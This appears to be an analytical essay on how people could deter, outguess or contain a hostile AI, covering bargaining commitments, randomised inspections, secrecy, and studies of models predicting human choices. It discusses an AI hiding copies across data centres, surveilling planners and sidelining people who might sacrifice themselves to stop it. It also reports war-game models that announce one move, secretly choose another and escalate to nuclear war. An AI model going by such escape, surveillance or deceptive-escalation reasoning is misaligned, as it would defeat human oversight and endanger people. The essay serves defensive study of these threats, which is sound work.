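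Some theories of rational choice recommend this directly. Updateless decision theory, roughly, tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. An agent that reasons this way might refuse to yield even if nothing bound it to refuse. People could likewise refuse to yield to an AI that threatened to disable hospitals unless they gave it more computers. An elected government would find it hard to keep refusing, since the patients' families would want a deal.

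Refusing to yield to threats protects an agent only against harm that the other side would inflict purely to influence it. An operator who switches off a faulty system to stop the damage will do so whatever the system's policy is. This gives people another reason to prefer denial, because a locked door still works against a system that ignores threats.

If both sides see an advantage in committing themselves, each has a reason to do it first. Baliga and Sjöström quote Schelling's example of two people haggling by letter. Each signs a binding final offer before receiving the other's. The offers are incompatible, so there is no sale, even though both wanted one.

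In the simplest version of their model, each side can try to commit itself to a demand, which the other side will accept unless it has committed itself too. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. If trying has very little downside, both sides try. If both succeed, neither can back down, and war follows even though neither chose it. This happens with probability q², which is 49 percent when q = 0.7.

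Making war more destructive can make it more likely. Suppose two sides are equally strong and each attempt to commit has an even chance of working. Suppose also that each side would lose something by trying to commit, and that only it knows how much, with any amount from 0 to 0.3 of what is at stake equally likely. If war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the stake, a side that commits successfully can win 0.6 of the total. If the damage would be 0.4, it can win 0.9, because the other side will give up more to avoid fighting. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the chance that each side tries to commit then rises from about 15 to 50 percent, and the chance of war rises from about 0.6 to 6 percent. A doomsday device might therefore make a conflict more likely by increasing what each side could win by committing first.

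Advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers two AI systems that choose their bargaining procedures in advance and let each other verify them. These commitments can be conditional. For example, one system might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. A system might also avoid learning what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. But if both systems do this, they may unknowingly lock in incompatible demands.

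Less drastic penalties could make such a clash survivable. A reader commenting on the model suggests that each side destroy part of what the other has taken, in proportion to how far its own share falls short. In the reader's example, both sides insist on 51 percent and each ends up with 47. People could build something similar into their threats by cutting off an AI's power one region at a time, but not by using a device that destroys everything at once.

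The model describes AI systems bargaining with each other. People bargaining with an AI would be at a disadvantage, because a program could commit itself within seconds, whereas a government might need months to pass a law ordering retaliation. The government might also be unable to repeal the law quickly if it learned that the AI had already bound itself never to yield. Lawmakers could let officials suspend the order in an emergency, but that would give the AI a reason to doubt that they would carry it out.

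## Does unpredictability help against a better reasoner?

An AI system that reasons better than people can often predict what they will do and prepare for it. But it can't predict how a fair die will land before anyone throws it. If people roll a die to choose among several good plans, even a superintelligence can know only the odds that they will choose each one.

### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann proved the central result in 1928, according to MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*. It covers contests between two sides in which each has a finite list of options and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each side may use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among its options at random with fixed probabilities. Von Neumann showed that the best average result one side can guarantee itself equals the lowest average to which the other side can hold it. This number is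 the value of the game. In symbols,

max_X min_Y XᵀAY = min_Y max_X XᵀAY = v

where A is the table of the first side's gains, X and Y are the two sides' probabilities, and v is the value. On the left, the first side settles its probabilities and the second then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second side has to settle first. Because the results are equal, a side that mixes correctly loses nothing if its opponent knows the probabilities, as long as the opponent doesn't know what the draw will be. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax principle* adds that neither side can profit by departing from its best strategy.

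In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. Against rock, such a player wins with paper, loses with scissors and draws with rock, so the average result is zero. The same is true against paper and scissors, so the player averages zero against any opponent, however clever. The drawback is that the player also averages zero against someone who always plays rock, when playing paper would win every time.

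Suppose someone hides at one of ten sites, chosen by a private random draw, and a searcher can check one site. Any searcher, from a child to a superintelligence, succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the hider habitually chooses one site 30 percent of the time, a searcher who notices can succeed 30 percent of the time by checking that site. If the searcher can watch the hider arrive, it succeeds every time.

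The right probabilities are sometimes unequal. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two sites, worth 3 and 1, and loses a site's value if an attacker hits it while it is unguarded.

| Chance of guarding the larger site | Average loss if the attacker picks the larger site | Average loss if the attacker picks the smaller site | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
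| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Guarding the larger site three times in four is best, because the attacker then does equally well at either site. Tossing a coin is worse than always guarding the larger site, so randomising badly can be worse than being predictable.

The guarantee applies only to the average loss. The defender who guards the larger site 75 percent of the time will still lose that site's full value of 3 in a quarter of the attacks on it. People who face many small attacks can rely on the average, but a low average is much less reassuring if a single loss would be fatal.

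### How badly people randomise

Most people cannot produce the randomness the theorem requires without help. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) notes that psychologists broadly agree that people follow systematic patterns that make their choices predictable. One reason is that people misunderstand what randomness looks like. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes evidence that people expect coin flips to balance out, so they think tails must come soon after a long run of heads. When they invent a sequence, they switch too often.

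Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, asked 20 students to say 300 digits from 1 to 9 in random order, one per second, and then to do it again. A program learned each student's favourite patterns from one sequence and used them to predict the other. One sequence kept returning to 2, 1, 9, 6 with small changes. Using the previous seven digits, the program correctly predicted the next one 27 percent of the time on average, compared with 11 percent by chance. For the most predictable student, it was right 46 percent of the time. If the digits were nine hiding places, the average student's habits would more than double a searcher's chance of finding them.

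These habits also differ from person to person. Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, collected pairs of sequences from 115 people. Their method rated two sequences from the same person as more similar than two from different people about 96.5 percent of the time. It worked nearly as well on 20 people whose sequences were a week apart. Birth dates and telephone numbers did not explain the patterns. An AI system with records of an official's past choices might therefore predict that official better than it could predict people in general, although officials rarely make hundreds of similar choices at one per second.

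Some people are much harder to predict than others. In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020), programs correctly predicted about 64 percent of people's choices between two symbols, but for a handful of people no program did better than a coin toss. It would be hard to know in advance whether the official in charge was one of them.

Competition may help people randomise a little better. People randomise better in competitive games with feedback, according to *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021), but the study of two-symbol choices found little difference when people could see their gains and losses. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026) compared rock-paper-scissors games between people with games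 against a random program, in an experiment with nine people. A few of the 216 sequences from games between people were more complex than any from games against the program, but with so many sequences, a few high scores could be due to chance.

Professional tennis players have spent years practising how to hide where they will serve. If they mix correctly, serves in each direction should win equally often, because otherwise they could win more by using the better one more. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise Gender and Equilibrium Play*, tested this with nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory closely. But Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, calculated that most elite servers could win significantly more often with a different strategy. Even equal win rates would not prove that a player was unpredictable.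 A server who strictly alternated between left and right would use each half the time, but the receiver could predict every serve.

AI systems are already good at finding such patterns. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) described a program that beat people at the game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four general-purpose language models with 411 people in 300-round games against simple programs with exploitable habits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won more often than the people did and found the patterns much sooner. In the best-fitting explanation, people mostly tracked how often an opponent had used each move, while these models also tracked which move tended to follow which.

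OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than the people, and both the people and the models did little better than chance against the most complex program. That program was not random, so a better player could have beaten it. Because the opponents were all programs, the experiment doesn't measure how well the models would predict a human. But models are clearly improving. GPT-4 was worse than humans in a similar earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, and models newer than GPT-5.1 may well be better still.

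People can avoid this weakness by using a die or another physical device. They also have to accept the result, because rolling again whenever it looks wrong brings back the human pattern. A computer's random numbers may not be safe, because many programs calculate them from a starting value, and an AI system that had learned that value could calculate them too.

### Randomised patrols

Security forces already use software to randomise their work. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a program called ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport have used since August 2007 to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and where to send dog patrols. Officers can override its schedules, but according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues,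 2010), they chose not to.

The officers had previously rotated the checkpoints with some random changes, and never used the same one two days in a row. People show the same habit of switching too often in the laboratory. If one checkpoint were placed at random on one of five roads each day, each road would be covered 20 percent of the time. Under the officers' rule, an attacker who saw yesterday's checkpoint would know that road had no checkpoint today.

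ARMOR treats security as a game in which the police commit to their probabilities first and an attacker studies them before choosing a target. Jain and colleagues point out that committing to a known move in rock-paper-scissors guarantees a loss, but the side that goes first is never worse off for being able to commit to a mixed strategy. The program also accounts for each target's value. In simulations, three dog teams placed by ARMOR protected the airport better than six placed with equal probability everywhere.

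The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before the program, but the number of checkpoints also varied. Jain and colleagues, who built the program, warn against drawing too many conclusions from these figures and consider its continued use perhaps the best evidence that it works. Continued use shows that the police find the program useful, but not that it stops attackers.

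Choosing at random could help against an AI system that has copied itself across many machines. Suppose inspectors can search 10 of a country's 100 data centres each week and would recognise any hidden copy they found. A fixed rotation would cover every data centre in ten weeks, but a system that knew the rotation could move its copy before each visit. If the inspectors instead picked the 10 at random each week, they would have a 65 percent chance of finding the copy within ten weeks and 88 percent within twenty, wherever it moved.

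ARMOR needs an estimate of what an attacker values, which people may not have for a rogue AI. They could use their own losses instead, as the defender of the two sites did. That kept the defender's average loss to at most 0.75 whatever the attacker wanted, although knowing more about the attacker's goals might have lowered it further.

### Where randomness does not help

Randomness limits what an opponent gains by predicting people, but it doesn't make those people stronger. If the searcher can check five of the ten sites at once, it succeeds half the time, and if it can check all ten, it always succeeds. Likewise, if an AI system can block every way of shutting it down, a random choice among them will always fail.

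Randomising can also waste a good plan. Suppose one plan has a 50 percent chance of working and another has a 10 percent chance, and the AI cannot prepare for either. Tossing a coin between them lowers the chance of success to 30 percent. Randomising is worthwhile only when the AI could defeat the better plan by expecting it. In chess, where both players can see the whole board, there is always a best move without randomising, and a weak player who moves at random plays worse. The attack on KataGo succeeded because it exploited a particular weakness, and the amateur who used it was following a method, not moving at random.

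A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only the options on the list. The hider with ten sites is safe 90 percent of the time from a searcher who can only pick one site to search. A superintelligence might instead bribe the driver or follow the food deliveries. To calculate the odds, people would have to list every such method, and a better reasoner would probably think of some they had missed.

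The theorem also assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most conflicts with an AI system would leave room for a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. People could still use a mixed strategy to limit their losses, but they might miss a better deal if they relied on it alone.

An AI system can use randomness too, and it would find it easier than people do to follow a random draw exactly. If it picked one of 1,000 computers at random to hide on, human investigators who checked one of them would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, however well they understood its goals.

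### Keeping the draw secret

A random choice protects people only while the AI does not know the result. Suppose an AI searching the ten sites might see the draw through a hacked phone or camera, and otherwise has to guess. A 10 percent chance of seeing the draw raises its overall chance of success from 10 to 19 percent, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 55 percent. The hider with a 30 percent habit would therefore be safer choosing in a private room than a hider who rolls a perfect die but whom the AI can watch half the time.

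*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes protected communications to keep people's plans from a hostile AI. It describes a scenario in which a company's new model secretly spreads copies of itself over the internet. If the model could hack phones and other surveillance devices, it would always know what people were planning and could spend its computing power on thinking several moves ahead instead of guessing what they would do.

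The post compares people under surveillance to White in a one-sided form of chess. White sees only the white pieces and Black's pawns, while Black sees the whole board. Black secretly writes down the moves of its other pieces and announces a move only when it captures something or gives check. If White unknowingly tries an illegal move, White gets another attempt.

To reduce the AI's advantage, the post suggests that key decision-makers meet in secure rooms like those governments use for classified discussions, so that the AI would have to prepare for several possible plans. The chess comparison shows why information matters, but the post includes no games or experiments that measure how much secrecy would help. It also concerns an AI of roughly human ability, whereas a superintelligence might infer much of a plan from who entered the room and what they did afterwards.

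Secrecy is hardest to maintain once people start to act, because commanders have to send orders and teams have to travel. Rolling the die just before acting reduces this problem, because nobody can leak a choice that hasn't been made. But the team must then be ready to carry out every plan on the list, which takes more training and equipment than preparing for one. Other governments and the team's own commanders would also know less about what it would do, which could cause dangerous misunderstandings.

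### Clear threats and secret draws

Deterrence requires people to be predictable in some ways. A system will hold back to avoid a penalty only if it knows which acts bring the penalty and expects to be safe otherwise. If people switched off peaceful systems at random, a system would have less reason to stay peaceful. The madman theory has the same weakness when a leader seems erratic about everything.

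People can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the rule and the odds while keeping each draw secret. For example, they could announce that they will delete any copy they find outside approved machines, and that they search a tenth of all data centres every week. A system would then know how to avoid deletion but not which data centres would be searched. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance also combine a clear trigger with an uncertain result.

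Publishing the odds that a target is guarded can even prevent an attack. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 by hitting an unguarded target and loses 10 if the target is guarded. If guards are present with probability c, an attack is worth 30 − 40c on average. Staying away is worth 0, so the attacker will attack unless guards are present more than 75 percent of the time. If the true figure is 80 percent, an attacker that knows this expects to lose 2 and stays away, but one that believes the figure is 60 percent expects to gain 6 and attacks. Hiding the odds would then cause an attack with a one-in-five chance of finding the target unguarded.

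The attacker also has to believe the published odds. Someone planning an attack on an airport can watch the checkpoints for weeks and count how often each one is in use. An AI system could do the same with routine inspections of data centres. A countermeasure that people would use only once, such as cutting off a region's electricity, has no past uses to count, so the system would have to take their word for the odds.

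## Can an AI foresee irrational or self-sacrificing behaviour?

People in a conflict with an AI system would not randomise most of their choices, so the system could try to predict them. Its accuracy would depend on what it was predicting. It might try to predict what a population will do on average, such as how many households will obey an order to disconnect their computers, or what one person will do, such as whether the manager of a certain data centre will cut the power. It might also need to predict whether anybody will do something rare and extreme, like setting fire to the building while still inside. Some people will know that the system is trying to predict them, and may change their plans because of it.

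Averages are the easiest to predict. If 30 percent of households would ignore an order and each decides independently, about 300,000 in a million will ignore it, give or take a thousand. For any one household, a system that knows only this rate can do no better than guess that the household will obey, and it will be wrong 30 percent of the time. Rare acts are harder to predict because there are few past examples to learn from. A person who knows about a prediction can also deliberately make it wrong.

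### Irrational but regular

A choice is irrational, roughly, if another available choice would have served the person's own goals better. It is unpredictable if nobody else can tell in advance what it will be. Someone who panics whenever an alarm sounds is irrational but easy to predict. Rolling a die to choose among good hiding places is rational, even though it makes the person's choice hard to predict.

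Many human mistakes follow patterns. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain but play safe when a gain is likely. With losses, people tend to play safe when the chance is small and gamble when it is large. Lotteries and insurance companies can rely on these habits without knowing anything about a particular customer.

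People show similar habits in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people favour rock on the first move. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), 36 out of 90 people made next moves that depended significantly on how the last round had ended. An opponent who knows such a habit can exploit it, so acting irrationally protects people only if they do it in a way the AI has not learned.

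### A model trained on ten million choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a model to predict human choices. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments included gambling, learning and memory tasks, which the researchers rewrote as text. They trained the model on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest.

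Centaur predicted the new participants better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 percent. The specialised models gave it about 57 percent, and Llama without the extra training gave it 56 percent. (These figures convert the paper's logarithmic scores into probabilities.)

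Centaur's input included a person's earlier choices in the experiment when it predicted the next one, so this tests how well it predicts individuals. An advantage of seven percentage points is useful over thousands of choices, but it would leave a hostile system far from certain about any single one.

Centaur also worked in some unfamiliar situations. Its training included a task in which people sent spaceships to look for treasure. When the story was about magic carpets instead, Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of about 60 percent, compared with 54 percent for a specialised model. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, it gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19 percent, compared with 15 percent for plain Llama. Scores on different tasks are not strictly comparable, because some tasks allow more answers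 than others.

The extra training took about five days on one graphics chip. A hostile system with stolen computers could easily do the same training if it could get the data.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. A critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), accepts that the model predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns, particularly about the idea that a model that matches people's behaviour must work similarly to their minds. A hostile AI would not need a theory of the mind if its predictions were good enough. But the dispute matters for unfamiliar situations, because a model that has learned what people usually choose, but not why, may go wrong when their usual reasons no longer apply.

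A war against an AI system would be unfamiliar. In psychology experiments, people usually choose from a short list of options and have little to lose, whereas in such a war the manager of a data centre might risk her life to do something nobody had considered.

In another test, Centaur had to predict choices in four simple economic games, made either by people or by an artificial player with similar overall statistics. It was right 64 percent of the time about people but only 35 percent of the time about the artificial player. Centaur learned from ordinary human irrationality, so the result suggests that people who wanted to confuse such a model would have to act in ways people normally don't.

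### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Most AI systems have not had Centaur's special training, and in 2024 they were worse at predicting people's choices. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models of that period, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical question was whether someone would rather have $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each question.

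When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payout. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, where 1 would be a perfect match, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4 Turbo predicted people's choices best, with a correlation of 0.64. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to human behaviour than its predictions about humans were.

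Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from books and articles whose editors had removed many mistakes. But people also expect one another to be rational. In a second experiment, GPT-4o inferred what someone wanted from what they had chosen, and its conclusions correlated with people's at 0.97. A human general might therefore misjudge an enemy much as these models did.

Those models are now more than two years old, and the evidence about newer ones is mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering still choose the option with the highest expected gain unless instructed otherwise. People usually ask more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, but the models showed the opposite tendency. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models became more human-like on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational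 answers on tasks about beliefs.

Models can also predict the direction of a human mistake but misjudge its size. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a task in which people forecast the next day's demand for a product. When demand is stable, it is best to ignore the previous day's error, but people adjusted their forecasts by 59 percent of it. The language models also overreacted, but less than people did.

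These newer studies mostly examine how models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence about how they predict others. An economist may choose rationally and still know that her customers don't. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models gave similar answers whether they were predicting people's choices or choosing for them, but this may no longer be true. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of reasoning and conversational models, also warns of systematic differences between models and people and recommends caution in using models to stand in for people.

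The assumption that people are rational also seems easy to correct. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trained a language model on the same collection of gambles and got good predictions of people's choices. A hostile AI that kept misjudging people could collect examples of its mistakes and learn from them, so people should not expect this weakness to last through a long conflict.

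### Being too clever in guessing games

The outcome of many conflicts depends on how far ahead the other side thinks. Economists study this with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If everyone worked this out and picked 33, the best choice would be about 22. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of one another repeat this reasoning until they reach 0.

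Real players usually stop much earlier. In one experiment with 18 students per game, the average choice was 29. If the target were two-thirds of that average, the winning number would be about 19, and a perfectly logical player who chose 0 would probably lose. To win, a player has to think only slightly further ahead than the others.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, play 16 versions of this game. They told the models who the opponents were and compared the models' answers with those of people in earlier experiments. The models adjusted sensibly, choosing numbers near 0 against people at a game theory conference and much higher numbers against first-year students. But the models still overestimated their opponents, and they often lost because they played "too smart", according to HSE University's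 *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*.

The same models all missed a simple solution when there were only two players. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always nearer the lower one, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose. Most people also missed this in an earlier experiment, where only 10 percent of undergraduates and 37 percent of people at economics and psychology conferences chose 0. The models could overestimate other players' reasoning while making mistakes in their own.

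Alekseenko and colleagues gave the models descriptions of opponents rather than live opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), people played for real money against both humans and language models. Participants chose significantly lower numbers against the models than against humans, mainly because more of them chose 0. Some explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

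People therefore change their behaviour when they know they face an AI. A system that had learned only from records of people playing each other would miss this change. In this game, people moved closer to perfect rationality, so an AI that overestimated their rationality might have been less wrong than usual. In a war, they might instead become more frightened or more reckless, and nobody has records of people fighting a war against an AI.

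### Reading an opponent over many rounds

In a repeated game, a player can learn an opponent's habits. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The language models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that accounted for the employee's likely reactions to its choices.

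OpenAI's GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, about as much as the people did. The older GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, but instructing it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own brought out an ability it had not been using and raised its average to 27.8.

But higher earnings don't always mean better predictions. The same instruction raised the earnings of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than random guesses.

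In a second experiment, GPT-5 and 184 people played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adapted to the more sophisticated programs better than people did. A system would need this skill against someone who knows it is trying to predict them. If an official expects the system to guard the front door, she may choose the back door, and a system that reasons one step further will guard that instead. People can remove the advantage of reasoning further by choosing at random. Otherwise, GPT-5's result suggests that they should not count on outthinking a recent model.

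The programs in this experiment followed fixed rules, so the results do not show how well GPT-5 would predict a human's behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that earlier models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma did well against several well-known strategies, but won more slowly against opponents that adapted to them.

### Models in war games

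War games are closer to a real conflict, but the players still have nothing at stake. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with language models that played the same roles in a two-move military crisis. The humans and the models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models did not reproduce how the players' backgrounds and personal preferences influenced their decisions. Their output might roughly indicate what a typical group of officers would do, but it would be a poor guide to how one officer would differ from another.

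Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose its real action. Payne scored the actions on a scale where the first use of tactical nuclear weapons was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions, not the scores.

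| Model | Average error of forecasts | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

More than half of each model's forecasts were close, but some of the worst came at decisive moments. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive when it was about to lose, and it won six of eight.

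Its opponents were slow to recognise the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 had built a reputation over 18 turns for doing less than it threatened. On the nineteenth, Gemini predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. One of the random accidents that Payne had built into the game then escalated this to all-out nuclear war.

In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. A player who forecast restraint on all 19 turns of the first game would have been right 95 percent of the time and would still have lost everything. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a system can foresee a rare, extreme act.

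Models also sometimes assumed that others reasoned as they did. Once nuclear weapons were involved, Claude often went further than it had announced. Payne considers this a deliberate strategy, but GPT-5.2, which was usually more consistent, attributed it to poor self-control. An AI system could similarly mistake a human's calculated sacrifice for a loss of nerve.

All the opponents in Payne's games were models, so these forecasts are not evidence of how well an AI would predict human leaders. Models trained on similar text might predict one another more easily than they predict people, or the sudden change in GPT-5.2 might have been stranger than anything a human leader would do. The accidents also made some actions impossible to foresee, and success in the games depended mainly on territory.

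### Would an AI expect people to sacrifice themselves?

Someone who gives up her life to stop an AI system may be acting rationally. Suppose a technician can destroy the system's power supply only by staying in a burning building, and that doing so would save 1,000 strangers. If she values each stranger's life at a hundredth of her own, saving all of them matters ten times as much to her as her own survival. An AI that assumed she was rational but cared only about herself would fail to predict her choice. The gambling experiments can't show whether models make this mistake, because only money was at stake.

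Researchers cannot ethically run experiments in which people choose to die, so they have little systematic data on such acts. But history and fiction are full of them, from soldiers who throw themselves on grenades to the biblical Samson, who pulls down a temple on his enemies and himself. A model trained on these stories should have learned that people sometimes sacrifice themselves. Its predictions might even overstate how often they do, because people rarely tell stories about the guards who went home instead of dying at their posts.

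An AI system could predict that somebody will sacrifice their life to stop it much more easily than it could predict who. Suppose 2,000 people work at places where they could cripple the system at the cost of their lives, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so. If they decide independently, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one of them will.

A system that could read their messages might narrow down who would sacrifice themselves. Suppose its test correctly flagged 90 percent of those people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 22 of the 2,000 people, about two of whom would be real threats. If the system could get all 22 moved to other jobs, the chance of a successful sacrifice would fall from 86 to about 18 percent. In a city of a million people, however, the same test would flag about 10,000 harmless people, far too many to remove quietly.

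Probably no one could build a test that good. The system would need many past cases to learn from, and few people who sacrificed themselves left records of what they were thinking beforehand. Many people also don't know what they would do until they face the choice, so their messages would contain no plan. Those who did have a plan could hide it if they knew the system was reading their messages.

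Organised sacrifice is easier to foresee. When Japanese pilots began deliberately crashing into Allied ships in large numbers in late 1944, the tactic shocked the Allies, but within months they were arranging their fleets to defend against it. The first engineer who burned down a data centre with herself inside might surprise an AI system, but it would then guard the other data centres.

It could also protect itself without predicting what any particular person will do. One determined person may be able to destroy a system housed in a single building, but if the system were copied across thousands of machines, each sacrifice would remove only a small part of its computing power. A superintelligence would presumably expect that some people would give their lives to stop it, and would make sure that no one person's sacrifice could do it serious harm.

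### When the AI gets people wrong

An AI system that expects people to be more rational or selfish than they are may leave something unguarded because only a person willing to die would attack it. This mistake helps people once a conflict has begun, but it makes the conflict harder to prevent, because the system may not believe threats that people would carry out.

In the earlier example, an AI system would gain 10 by defying a threat to the electricity grid and lose 90 if people carried out the threat, so any risk above 10 percent should make it hold back. Suppose the true risk is 30 percent, but the system puts it at 2 percent because it thinks hardly anyone would ruin their own country for revenge. It then attacks, expecting an average gain of 8 when the true average is a loss of 20. People suffer the attack they were trying to deter, and quite possibly the loss of the grid as well.

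People willing to make a terrible sacrifice therefore need the AI to know this in advance. That may be difficult, because the best evidence of their willingness is having made such a sacrifice before. In Payne's games, the few threats that worked came mostly from models that had already shown they would act on them.

A system that does expect sacrifice might become more cautious. Suppose it values winning at 100, peace at 20 and failure at −50. With a 55 percent chance of winning, an attack is worth 32.5 on average. If the system realises that some people would give their lives to stop an attack, and lowers its estimate of its chance of winning to 45 percent, the attack is worth only 17.5, which is less than the value of peace.

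The result changes if the system also thinks that somebody may sacrifice themselves to destroy it even if it stays peaceful. If it puts the chance of this at 40 percent, peace is worth only 12, and attacking becomes the better option again. So whether expecting sacrifice leads the system to keep the peace or attack depends largely on whether it believes that staying peaceful would prevent the sacrifice. A few people who publicly swore to destroy every AI system, whatever it took, could make an attack more likely, even if most people wanted peace.

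Payne's games include a similar choice, but the danger was a nuclear attack rather than self-sacrifice. In a scenario where each side feared that the other would strike first, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, on the grounds that its chance to act first was disappearing. In another game of the same scenario, Claude at first held back because it judged the intelligence about an enemy attack too uncertain. The same scenario led one model to attack and another to wait, so it would be hard to predict how a particular AI system would react.

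Even a believable threat may not make a system back down. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons in these games, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. After actual nuclear use, the figure was 14 or 18 percent, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The scenarios often described backing down as disastrous, so models might behave differently if they had something to gain from peace.

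An AI system that expected people to sacrifice themselves would also have reason to distrust the people it depended on. It could not lock every engineer out of the power stations while it needed them to keep the electricity on. But it could try to replace them with robots sooner than it otherwise would, starting where one person could do the most damage.
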